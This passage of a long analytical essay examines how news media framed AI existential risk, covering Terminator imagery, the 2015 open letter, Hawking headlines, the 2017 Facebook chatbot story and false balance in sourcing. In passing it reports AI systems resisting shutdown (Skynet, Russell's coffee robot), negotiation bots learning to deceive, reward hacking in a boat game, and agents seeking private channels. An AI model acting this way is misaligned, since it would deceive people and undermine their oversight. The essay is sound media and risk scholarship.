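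These researchers did think AI could cause harm. Bengio wanted people to worry about inequality, surveillance and warfare. Joanna Bryson, who led an AI research group at the University of Bath, said AI was already helping to destroy democracies. She and Lawrence gave the new film some credit, because it might make people think about autonomous weapons. They objected that the picture distracted people from how existing machines were being used by drawing attention to one that did not exist.

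Bryson also objected that the press treated AI as if somebody had dug it out of the ground or found it on Mars, when it is a technology that people make and use. She wanted newspapers to show the cubicles where Google's and Facebook's developers work. She skipped over Terminator stills as she would an advert, and Lawrence assumed that any article with one was clickbait.

BBC News noted that outlets had put Terminator stills on stories about fairly small advances, and that journalism schools would advise against misleading people for clicks. Its own article also carried pictures from the films, though it had more reason to than most because it was about a Terminator film. It ended by asking readers to be honest about whether they would have clicked without the killer robot photo. The question amounts to an admission that newsrooms choose the picture to attract readers, whether or not it helps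 them understand the story. The article gave no figures on whether the picture does attract readers.

### Was it ever "100 percent"?

LeCun was exaggerating, and others have made similar claims without counting. The AI Myths project, which corrects misconceptions about AI, calls Terminator images "ubiquitous" on its page *AI = shiny humanoid robots*. A 2021 psychology paper, *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, states that the popular press typically illustrates AI with threatening fictional robots such as the Terminator.

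The available counts are lower. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that robots made up 16% of the objects pictured with AI articles in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019, and 7% in the year after ChatGPT appeared. People made up 44% and 45% in the same periods. Kong, whom they cite, found people in 72% of the New York Times's news photographs about AI and 85% of China Daily's. None of these figures separates Terminators from other robots, and the German publications were quality titles. The German sample begins in 2019, so it can't confirm what LeCun remembered from before 2017.

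Zhai and colleagues, however, used software to sort news images from a website about AI, and found that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and her co-authors had doubts about the study because Zhai's team did not name all the news outlets or explain in detail how the software classified pictures. Even if robots in general were becoming more common, LeCun could be right that Terminators were disappearing, since picture editors may have been replacing film stills with stock images of white plastic robots.

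### The case for the comparison

In 2022 skluug argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk post, that people who warn about AI should stop denying that the danger resembles *The Terminator*. In skluug's view, people may build machines that are more powerful than themselves and don't share their goals, and this is plausible as a film plot for the same reasons that it is plausible as a real danger.

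The post's best evidence comes from the films' dialogue. Skynet doesn't hate anyone, so it isn't the spontaneously hateful machine that Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky all rejected. In the first film, it decides to exterminate humanity because it sees all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This is close to the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot, which also acts against people because they might switch it off.

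skluug also replied to Dylan Matthews of Vox, who had written that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator. Matthews relied on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second of them, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano answered that he had meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". So at least one leading researcher accepted the comparison for part of what he feared.

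Matthew Yglesias, who had put the Terminator question to Piper on the 2021 podcast, defended the comparison in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He recommended the films as small talk. Few people will read Bostrom, and Yglesias admitted that he had skimmed *Superintelligence* himself, but almost anyone can follow a story in which a defence computer ordered to eliminate threats decides that humanity is the threat. He also thought the films were right about the politics. The heroine of the second film tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying one research programme, which would not work if rival armies were all building similar systems.

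Yglesias answered the BBC's researchers. He agreed that a program for playing Go was not going to declare war, but called the point about controlling a body a red herring, since Skynet kills most people by launching missiles. He also took the annoyance of "complacent" researchers as good evidence that worried ones should embrace the films. But the sceptics' annoyance shows only that they believe the films spread fear, not that the films do so or that the people they frighten come away with an accurate idea of the risk.

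Some commenters on skluug's post objected that the films give a few minutes to Skynet's decision and hours to people beating robots in physical fights. Viewers could conclude that androids are the danger and that humanity would stand a chance. skluug had already conceded that the films leave out superintelligence, and said that the real risk was therefore "worse than Terminator". After the comments, skluug said the post's most glaring gap was its failure to address the prominence of killer robots, and withdrew the charge that people who warn about AI but reject the comparison for fear of sounding crazy are fundamentally dishonest.

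Another reply was that the people most put off by a comparison with an action film may be the engineers and officials whom those warning about AI most need to convince. But one commenter reported that when he explained AI risk, the comparison made it feel more real to people without making it seem less plausible.

Even if skluug and Yglesias are right, they defended only the plot of the films, which doesn't justify using the picture. Yglesias wrote that the AI risk in the films has nothing to do with Schwarzenegger, and advised anyone using the comparison to make clear that they mean events that happen largely offscreen. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis on AI in the media, notes that the films rarely show Skynet. A picture editor who wants a still from *The Terminator* will therefore nearly always end up with the android, which the comparison's defenders tell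 people to ignore.

### What robot pictures do to readers

People who warned about AI risk expected the picture to make readers treat the risk as a joke, while sceptics expected it to frighten readers. Both could be right about different readers, but neither group had measured the effect.

Many readers already had films in mind. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 American adults in February 2016 to choose the best film about AI from a list. *I, Robot* got 27% and *The Terminator* 18%, while about one in five people had seen none of them. The share who had seen *The Terminator* may have been higher than 18%, because some who had seen it could have preferred another film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 online survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Of these, 40% named films and television shows as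 a source of information about AI, 42% named television reports and commentary, and 32% named magazine or online articles.

Watching science fiction does not seem to turn people against AI. In a March 2020 survey of American adults, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). The films may not have caused the difference, because people who like technology may watch more science fiction.

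The same survey contained the most relevant experiment. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed 1,936 people a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The researchers separately assigned people at random to see no picture, pictures of Siri and an Amazon speaker, pictures of two friendly real robots, or three images from films: Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a scale from 0 to 4.

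The pictures alone made no statistically significant difference to support, but the text made a small one. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the alarming one. Pictures and text also had a small combined effect. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful statement with Siri and the speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming statement with the film villains. This gap of about half a point overstates the effect of the pictures, because the two groups also read different statements and were the most extreme of 16.

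The experiment is mildly reassuring for sceptics who feared that a scary robot would turn the public against AI. Bingaman and colleagues did not ask whether the risk seemed silly or whether the people worried about it seemed credible, so the experiment doesn't test the complaint made by people who warn about AI risk. They also showed the Terminator together with two other images, and beside a sentence or two of text instead of a news article. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the Terminator image.

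Research on related subjects is mixed. *A Clearer Picture* (2015), an experiment with war reporting by Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, found that images alone influenced opinions more strongly than text alone. That finding may not apply to pictures of film robots, because war photographs are evidence of real events. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that describing AI in human-like terms had negligible immediate effects on readers, while texts explicitly about its risks did change their views. Obozintsev tested news articles on university students and also found few effects from hopeful or alarming coverage, though in their own words the students often drew on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment. If readers already have those images in mind, another film still in a newspaper may add little.

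Campaigners have tried to get editors to use other pictures. AI Myths proposes using pictures of humanoid robots only in articles about humanoid robots. Better Images of AI, a London nonprofit, commissions alternatives from artists and lets anyone use them for free. In an article about misalignment, these pictures would avoid falsely suggesting that the AI has a body and a grudge, although a badly specified goal remains hard to draw. They may not change opinions of AI much, since the pictures of Siri and the Amazon speaker had no more effect by themselves than the pictures of film villains did.

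## How did headlines turn a misspecified goal into hostile robots?

The open letter of January 2015 is the clearest case because it is short and several newsrooms covered it at once, so anyone can compare their headlines with its few paragraphs.

The letter followed a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers from 2 to 5 January. The organisers let in no reporters, and nobody could repeat another participant's remarks without permission. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), these rules were meant to encourage candid discussion.

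After an overview, the programme had one long session each on jobs, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. Another addressed the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which a machine improves its own design, and each improved version improves itself again. Bostrom and Musk spoke in that session, as did Bart Selman, a Cornell University computer scientist who was much less worried than they were.

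### What the letter asked for, and what the headlines made of it

The institute published the letter on 11 January. In four paragraphs, its signatories described recent progress in fields such as speech recognition and driverless cars, and called the potential benefits of AI huge. They recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention robots, superintelligence or extinction, or ask anyone to slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the full text.

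More than 70 people had signed the open letter by the day of its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more signed later. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did LeCun and Etzioni, who thought the danger was remote. A signature is therefore evidence that someone supported research on making AI reliable, but not that they feared a catastrophe.

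BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the signatories had made a recommendation rather than a pledge, and they wanted more research. The article itself was more accurate. It covered the hopes of ending disease and poverty as well as the more immediate worry about jobs. It came closest to the headline in a passage about restraints on AI systems, rather than on research, that would limit the damage if a system in charge of infrastructure broke down. Near the end, the article repeated Hawking's remark from December about the end of the human race, which does not appear in the letter.

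The technology site CNET presented machines as the attackers in its headline, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). The article itself also presented machines as a threat, opening with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt put that machine decades away. On the technology forum Slashdot, the user hypnosec then combined CNET's phrase with the BBC's idea of a promise in the title *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*, and summarised the letter as a plea that AI should not grow out of control.

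Lack of space does not explain these headlines. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was fair to the letter in six words, one fewer than the BBC's headline. AFP also listed the concerns that the signatories thought deserved study, including autonomous weapons, liability for driverless cars and the loss of control over AI systems. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was duller but also fair. Both outlets reported the possibility of losing control without exaggerating it.

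### Sofge's attack and his correction

Erik Sofge answered the BBC and CNET in the same week, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that many journalists were not just missing the point but "lying to you." He accused reporters of lazily reading a document online, interviewing nobody who wrote it, adding old quotations from Musk and Hawking, and finishing with a headline that evokes skeletal androids.

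Sofge had good evidence that the reporters were hasty. Neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who helped prepare the letter, and he showed that such people were available by interviewing two of them within days. But he offered no evidence that the reporters knew their headlines were wrong, so he did not show that they lied.

He interviewed Selman, who had worked on the letter and said it was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press. Selman complained that popular outlets always chose the extreme angle of superintelligence and AI taking over, which he said was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more interested in systems given a broad goal, and thought it reasonable to make sure "they don't achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". This is close to Russell's argument about badly specified goals, but Selman applied it to ordinary software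 and doubted that extra computing power would make a system's abilities explode.

The other was Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. She herself spoke of robots when describing the field in a hurry, saying the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people who were trying to build "beneficial robots and AI".

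Sofge concluded from these interviews that the institute saw runaway AI as a question for a few researchers to explore without much urgency. He described researchers who were extremely concerned about it as a tiny minority. Then, on 15 January, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, gives this date and describes the grants as a way of carrying out the letter's request.

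Sofge, who had accused other journalists of distorting the institute's position, added an update correcting his own account of it. He admitted that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps had underestimated how panicked Musk was.

Sofge could have found some warning signs earlier. In May 2014 Hawking, Russell and the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, wrote that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Their article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, named the institute as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem. The BBC had also told its readers that the institute worked on risks that could wipe out humanity, a fact Sofge made too little of. He was still right about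 the letter, since Musk's money paid for research and did not stop any.

The institute seems to have been relaxed about the quarrel. In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) listed the BBC, CNET and Popular Science together as examples of coverage, without comment.

### Hawking and the rise of the robots

Tegmark later complained in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that headlines such as "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" make many AI researchers roll their eyes. He wrote that such articles usually show an armed, evil-looking robot and neatly summarise the scenario that researchers do not worry about.

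In Tegmark's view, the hostile-robot scenario combines up to three mistakes. The first is to assume that a dangerous machine must be conscious. Tegmark replied that a person hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. The second is to assume that it must be evil. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood, but they want the dam and are more powerful than the ants. The third is to assume that it must be a robot.

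Tegmark also rejected the opposite error, that machines cannot have goals. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it steers toward a target, and that behavior is what matters to the person it is chasing. Denying that machines have feelings or desires therefore does not answer the misalignment argument.

Tegmark did not say who had published the headline or which of Hawking's remarks it reported. But in the 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the long-term effect of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Their examples were a machine that outsmarts financial markets and one that manipulates leaders, neither of which needs a body.

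Two headlines from 2016 can be compared directly with what Hawking said:

| Hawking's words | Headline |
|---|---|
| "we cannot predict whether their goals will be the same as ours" (interview with Larry King, June) | Nature World News: "Stephen Hawking warns of robot rebellion" |
| AI will be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" (Cambridge speech, October) | RT: "Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity" |

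In the Larry King interview, Hawking said that machines that can develop by themselves may end up with goals unlike ours, which is almost exactly what misalignment means. Nature World News (2016) quoted him accurately, but under a headline about rebellion. Rebellion implies that a machine knows what its makers want and refuses to do it, whereas a misaligned system may be doing exactly what its makers specified.

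Hawking's Cambridge speech lost more of its meaning in RT's report. Hawking said AI could bring great benefits as well as dangers, "like powerful autonomous weapons or new ways for the few to oppress the many", as the NZ Herald quoted him. RT's *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking* said robots could develop such weapons or find new methods to "oppress the many". Hawking was describing a small group of people using AI against everyone else, but RT replaced "the few" with robots. RT's headline also left out the hopeful half of Hawking's sentence, while the University of Cambridge's nine-word title, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, kept both halves.

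Hawking shared some of the blame. He warned about autonomous weapons, which are robots of a sort. In his most quoted warnings, he also named an outcome, the end of the human race, but said little about how it would happen, which left editors to fill the gap.

Even a full explanation did not guarantee a better headline. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* includes his story about the dam and the ants and the story of King Midas. Readers who reached them would have understood that the danger requires neither hatred nor robots.

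### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an experiment on negotiation. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how two programs had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own point values for the objects and could not see the other's. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

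The programs first learned by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people. They then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training strengthens whatever led to a higher score. When the researchers let both programs keep learning from each other, the programs drifted away from human English. The paper mentions this drift in one sentence, to explain why the team froze one program and trained only the other. The team also mixed in further training on the human dialogues.

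The programs' language drifted because their score depended on the deal, not on the English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a phrase such as "i i can i i i everything else" could mean that one program wanted three items and the other could have the rest. This is a small, harmless example of what Russell had described in 2014. The researchers cared about readable English but had left it out of the objective, and the programs lost it as they were optimized for points. Newspapers could have used the experiment to explain misalignment.

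Snopes, a fact-checking site, traced the chatbot story from Facebook's blog post of 14 June to a measured article in Fast Co. Design a month later. On 15 July Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential risk, and over the next two weeks the coverage became steadily more sinister. Quartz reported that one site ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

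By 1 August the Sun was asking "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked both. The Mirror ran "Robot intelligence is dangerous". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) noted that the British papers had all relied on the same June blog post, by then seven weeks old.

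Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so it had stopped certain experiments and changed the training. He said that if this counted as shutting down an AI, as the newspapers claimed, then every researcher who stops a job on a computer has done the same.

So "shut down" had some basis, but the motive was invented. "Their own language" came from Facebook, which had written in the June post that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". "Robots" was close to "bots", the researchers' word for the programs. The Independent later added a note to *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) explaining that the researchers had not been afraid of the results, but it kept the headline.

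The debunkers were right about this experiment, but the subject was less silly than some of them implied. McKay (2017), in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, acknowledged that there were probably good reasons not to let machines develop languages that people can't understand. Lewis and colleagues also found that their programs had learned to feign interest in a worthless object so that they could later "concede" it, a deception nobody had programmed. Quartz suggested that this might be the more concerning news, but most of the alarmed headlines were about the gibberish.

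In February 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to ask for private channels, and headlines again warned of machines plotting against people. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers behind the 2017 experiment, told Kahn that the agents had no doubt been trained partly on press coverage of it.

### Four changes, and what each does to expert opinion

These headlines changed the argument in four ways. They turned misalignment into malice, software into robots, a distant possibility into an imminent event, and a call for research into a call for a halt. No single headline did all four:

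| Coverage | Malice | Robots | Imminence | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News on the letter | No | No | No | Partly: "rein in" |
| CNET on the letter | Yes: "sociopathic" | No | No: "decades away" | No |
| Headline quoted by Tegmark | Implied by "rise" | Yes | No | No |
| Nature World News on Hawking | Yes: "rebellion" | Yes | No | No |
| RT on Hawking | Implied in the text | Yes | No | No |
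| Facebook chatbot stories | Often implied | Often | Yes: "emergency" | A routine change became an emergency stop |

The call for a halt is the weakest of the four in these cases. The BBC's wording suggested restraint rather than a ban, and the Facebook researchers had not called for anything.

Turning misalignment into malice does the most to confuse readers about expert opinion. If a reporter asks a researcher whether AI will turn against humanity out of spite, the researcher will say no. In an article that also quotes Russell or Bostrom, this looks like a rejection of their argument, though neither predicted spite. This could easily have happened to Selman. A reporter who quoted only his remark about AI taking over would have made him seem to dismiss the risk, and left out his endorsement of research on systems that pursue their goals in unexpected ways. The 2016 survey by AI Impacts avoided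 this confusion by showing researchers Russell's own words.

When headlines turn software into robots, experts may answer a question about engineering. LeCun told The Verge in 2017 that mastering the board game Go was "completely separate" from making "intelligent robots running round the streets", as The A.V. Club reported. He was right about Go, but a misaligned system would not need to run round the streets. LeCun also had reasons for doubting the misalignment argument itself, but that answer did not include them. The robot framing also affects which experts reporters call. For a story on the Facebook chatbots, one British tabloid quoted a robotics professor, who warned that similar technology could be lethal in military robots.

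Almost every expert, including those who warn about AI, will deny that the danger is imminent. None of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years. When a headline presents the takeover as happening now, "not for decades" sounds like a rebuttal, although Muehlhauser had written much the same for the World Economic Forum while warning about the risk.

Tegmark thought press quotations made the two camps look further apart than they were. His example was Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who knew only that remark might think Ng did not care about AI safety. According to Tegmark, Ng did care, but expected advanced AI to take longer and so prioritized nearer problems. Tegmark had a reason to play down disagreement, because he wanted broad support for safety research,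 but the letter's list of signatories supports him on this point.

Turning a call for research into a call for restraint makes experts look more alarmed than they are. The BBC's headline made everyone who signed the letter seem to want to hold AI back, including the founders of DeepMind, whose business was building it. Etzioni signed too, and the next year he published his poll under a headline denying that experts saw a threat. A person can support safety research and also think superintelligence is far away, but someone who read only the headlines would have concluded that he had changed his mind.

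## Did pairing one warner with one dismisser create false balance?

Reporters seldom wrote the headlines, but they did choose whom to quote. Many articles about AI risk quoted one person who warned of catastrophe and another who told readers not to worry. Usually a celebrity gave the warning and an engineer gave the reassurance, though in one 2017 pairing both were chief executives. Some writers took a side themselves, citing "actual" AI researchers to show that the celebrities were wrong.

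### Who spoke for each side

In December 2014, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported Hawking's best-known warning, which he gave in answer to a question about the new software he used to communicate. The article quoted 43 words from Hawking on the dangers of AI and, near the end, four from Musk. It said twice that "others" were less gloomy or less pessimistic, but the only example it gave was Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot, whom it quoted for 66 words.

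Carpenter was optimistic, but he did not call the danger imaginary. He expected full AI within a few decades, and he used 36 of his 66 words to say that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them. The article presented Hawking, a physicist, and Carpenter, a chatbot designer, as opponents, although both hedged, Hawking with "could" and Carpenter with "conceivably". No academic AI researcher appeared, although machine-learning specialists had helped build Hawking's software and would have been easy to find. RNZ (2014), New Zealand's public broadcaster, featured the same two men on 3 December.

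When Gates declared his concern in January 2015, reporters contrasted him with Eric Horvitz, who ran research at Microsoft, the company Gates had co-founded. VentureBeat set Gates against Horvitz, who had called doomsday scenarios "science fiction". The Week's *Bill Gates* quoted Gates and Musk, then turned to Horvitz, who "takes a different view". Horvitz did expect people to keep control of AI. But *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reproduces a passage in which he also told NPR that he had mixed feelings about runaway AI, and that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth "investing time and effort to be proactive". The pairing conveyed his doubt that disaster was likely but left out his support for precautions.

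In early 2015 the news site Fusion gave almost all of an article, now archived as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, to a reassuring engineer, Andrew Ng. The reporter listed Ng's jobs at Stanford, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, and quoted about 360 words from him. The reporter did not quote Musk or Hawking, and described them as "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The reporter added that not every practitioner was so optimistic, and gave one paragraph to Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google. But the 46 words quoted from Hassabis were about using technology responsibly and did not mention losing control of it.

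Ng's position was narrower than the headline. He saw no way for the software of the day to "turn evil", and said most people he talked to did not think sentience was on the way. Neither point bears on Russell's argument. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but did not know how to work productively on anything so distant. A reader could easily have mistaken this judgement about research priorities for a prediction that nothing would go wrong.

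Sofge, who had attacked the coverage of the open letter, explicitly set fame against expertise at the end of January in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He countered Gates, Musk and Hawking with four people: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the co-founders of an AI startup called Vicarious. He wrote that he had picked the four for their research experience, not their opinions, and he ran their answers almost unedited, which was much more than most reporters did. Still, two of the four came from one company, and four people are too few to support the headline's claim about what A.I. researchers know.

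Sofge's text was also more careful than his headline. He wrote that the question was "not a binary situation", and that researchers saw superintelligence as a low priority. LeCun told him that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was exaggerated but also misinterpreted. The magazine left these qualifications out of the title of a print story that March, "Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity". In that story, online as Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio feared that "crazy people" who believed the warnings might attack researchers. An MIT Technology Review reporter asked Bengio whether he had ever expected to have to explain that AI was not about to take over the world, which cast him as a dismisser before he answered.

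Other writers used the same contrast. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, named Gates as one of the big names in technology who were worried. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam noted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and then quoted four people who were. His quotation from LeCun came from Sofge's interviews, and his quotation from Ng also appears word for word in the Fusion article. A reader of all three pieces might have thought that the writers had surveyed the field independently, when they had partly drawn on one another's work.

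By July 2017 reporters could set up the pairing without an engineer. Solon (2017), in *Killer robots?*, covered Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg for the Guardian as "the world's nerdiest fight" and quoted no researcher. The article recalled that the explosion of a SpaceX rocket had destroyed a satellite Facebook planned to use, and it ended with "Your move, Mark." *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), a report by the news agency AFP, treated the exchange as a sign of a "rift in the tech community" over whether AI would be a blessing or a curse. Two executives cannot show where a community stands. Their claims were also compatible, since AI could prevent accidents through driverless cars, as Zuckerberg said, and still outgrow human control later, as Musk warned.

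The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg became a contest over who understood AI better. Fortune (2017) reported that after Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding limited, Zuckerberg mentioned a Facebook paper that had won a prize at a leading computer vision conference. Quillette (2017) complained of "dangerously lazy journalism" by some outlets that dismissed the whole story as silly, as if anyone who worried about AI were afraid of *Terminator 2*.

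A reporter could open with a warner and a dismisser and still go beyond their disagreement. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) began with a dinner in November 2014 at which Zuckerberg, LeCun and others from Facebook failed to change Musk's mind. Metz then quoted Etzioni, who claimed that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument". But Metz also reported that DeepMind and OpenAI had set up safety research groups, and he described a small example of misalignment, an OpenAI program that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats.

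Metz ended with Hassabis, who said both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. Hassabis did not think the threat had arrived, but wanted to prepare for it in the meantime. This third position came from the head of one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but readers reached it only after the feud between Musk and Zuckerberg.

### Alexander's satire and his list

Scott Alexander mocked the coverage in an August 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, though he conceded at the start that the media had done a much better job than he expected. He invented news items about other dangers in the style of AI stories. In one, carbon dioxide at 500 parts per million could set off runaway warming, but "more conservative scientists" tell the public not to worry because levels "are not that high yet". The joke is that the second group of scientists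 has not disagreed with the first, which was also largely true of Ng and Russell.

In another item, experts announce that Russia will not invade Ukraine because one battalion cannot make parachute drops at night, although Russia could invade in other ways. Alexander also made fun of habits unrelated to pairing. A report on an asteroid that could hit the Earth turns into advice about landslides, a warning about nuclear war ends with the loss of manufacturing jobs, and a rigorous explanation of climate change appears under a still from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*.

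The satire contains no real articles, so it cannot show how often reporters did any of this. It also works best on people who already agree with Alexander. The items are funny because everyone accepts that nuclear war and plagues are real dangers, but a sceptic would deny that superintelligence belongs with them. One reader defended the press in the comments, writing that reporters who looked into the subject found that only a few researchers and organisations, mostly outside the academic mainstream, described AI as an existential risk, and reported that.

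In May 2015 Alexander responded to Sofge, the Fusion interview and Naam in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quoting all three and accusing Naam of citing only the same few cherry-picked sceptics as everyone else. He replied with a list of twelve researchers, two of whom, Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, were dead. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that future AIs "will not be under our control". Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks, had called Russell's concerns reasonable. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected the risks to become practically important once machines passed human level, which he thought would happen in the mid-2020s. Sutton, Schmidhuber and Legg all met Sofge's own test of research experience, so he could have chosen any of them.

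Alexander showed that serious researchers took superintelligence seriously, but his list is weaker evidence that they feared it. He included anyone who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a "near-term singularity", when machines begin to outstrip people very fast. Some of those listed looked forward to superintelligence, including Hans Moravec, a roboticist who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

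Alexander worried that his list would make the field look deeply divided, and spent the rest of the post arguing that it was not. He wrote that the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both, and so did the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk. Both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic. Readers would not have learned of this agreement from headlines about Musk and LeCun. Yet LeCun, whom reporters cast as the leading sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures".

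Alexander thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Some people thought researchers could deal with the problem when it came, while others feared a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so fast that only work done beforehand would help. Alexander doubted that most AI researchers had understood that possibility. Krakovna (2015) welcomed his conclusion in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, and was encouraged that there was "less controversy than one might expect".

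Alexander was right that the articles hid common ground, but he understated the disagreement by describing both camps in the mildest terms. One of his readers wanted far more than a few people working on the problem and jokingly accepted the label of fanatic. Musk had already given $10 million to the cause. A sceptic who would tolerate two or three researchers and a donor who wants to pay for dozens both favour "some research", but they disagree about how much danger there is.

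### Too little concern, too much, or neither

People who took the risk seriously had a good case that the pairing understated expert concern. In the winter of 2014–2015, the press quoted a physicist and two businessmen who were worried about AI, and the AI researchers Ng, LeCun and Bengio in response. This suggested that people stop worrying about AI once they learn how it works. Russell was a counterexample, an AI researcher who took the risk seriously, but none of the articles by Sofge, Fusion or Naam quoted him.

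Reporters did not invent the contrast, and they are right to check a celebrity's claim with an engineer. The problem is consulting only engineers who disagree with the celebrity. Engineers are also not neutral judges of their own work. Alexander said in the comments under his list that he could accept distrusting AI researchers as biased or distrusting outsiders as ignorant, but that doing both left nobody to trust.

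The opposite charge, that pairing exaggerated the concern, depends on few researchers having shared it. Sofge wrote in his Popular Science article on the open letter that the extremely concerned were "in the extreme minority", but the phrase was his own and he gave no figure. Selman, who had played down an AI takeover in the same article, was more measured. He called runaway AI a problem for "a few people" to define, and compared this work to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic disaster purely out of curiosity. If Selman spoke for most of his colleagues, an article that gave a warner half the space greatly overrepresented a small group.

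But Selman doesn't clearly support that side. In 2018 he told Metz that researchers were creating very powerful systems and that "we cannot understand their impact". This is compatible with his 2015 remark, because a person can worry about powerful systems without expecting a takeover. But a reporter could have quoted him as a dismisser in 2015 and as a warner in 2018.

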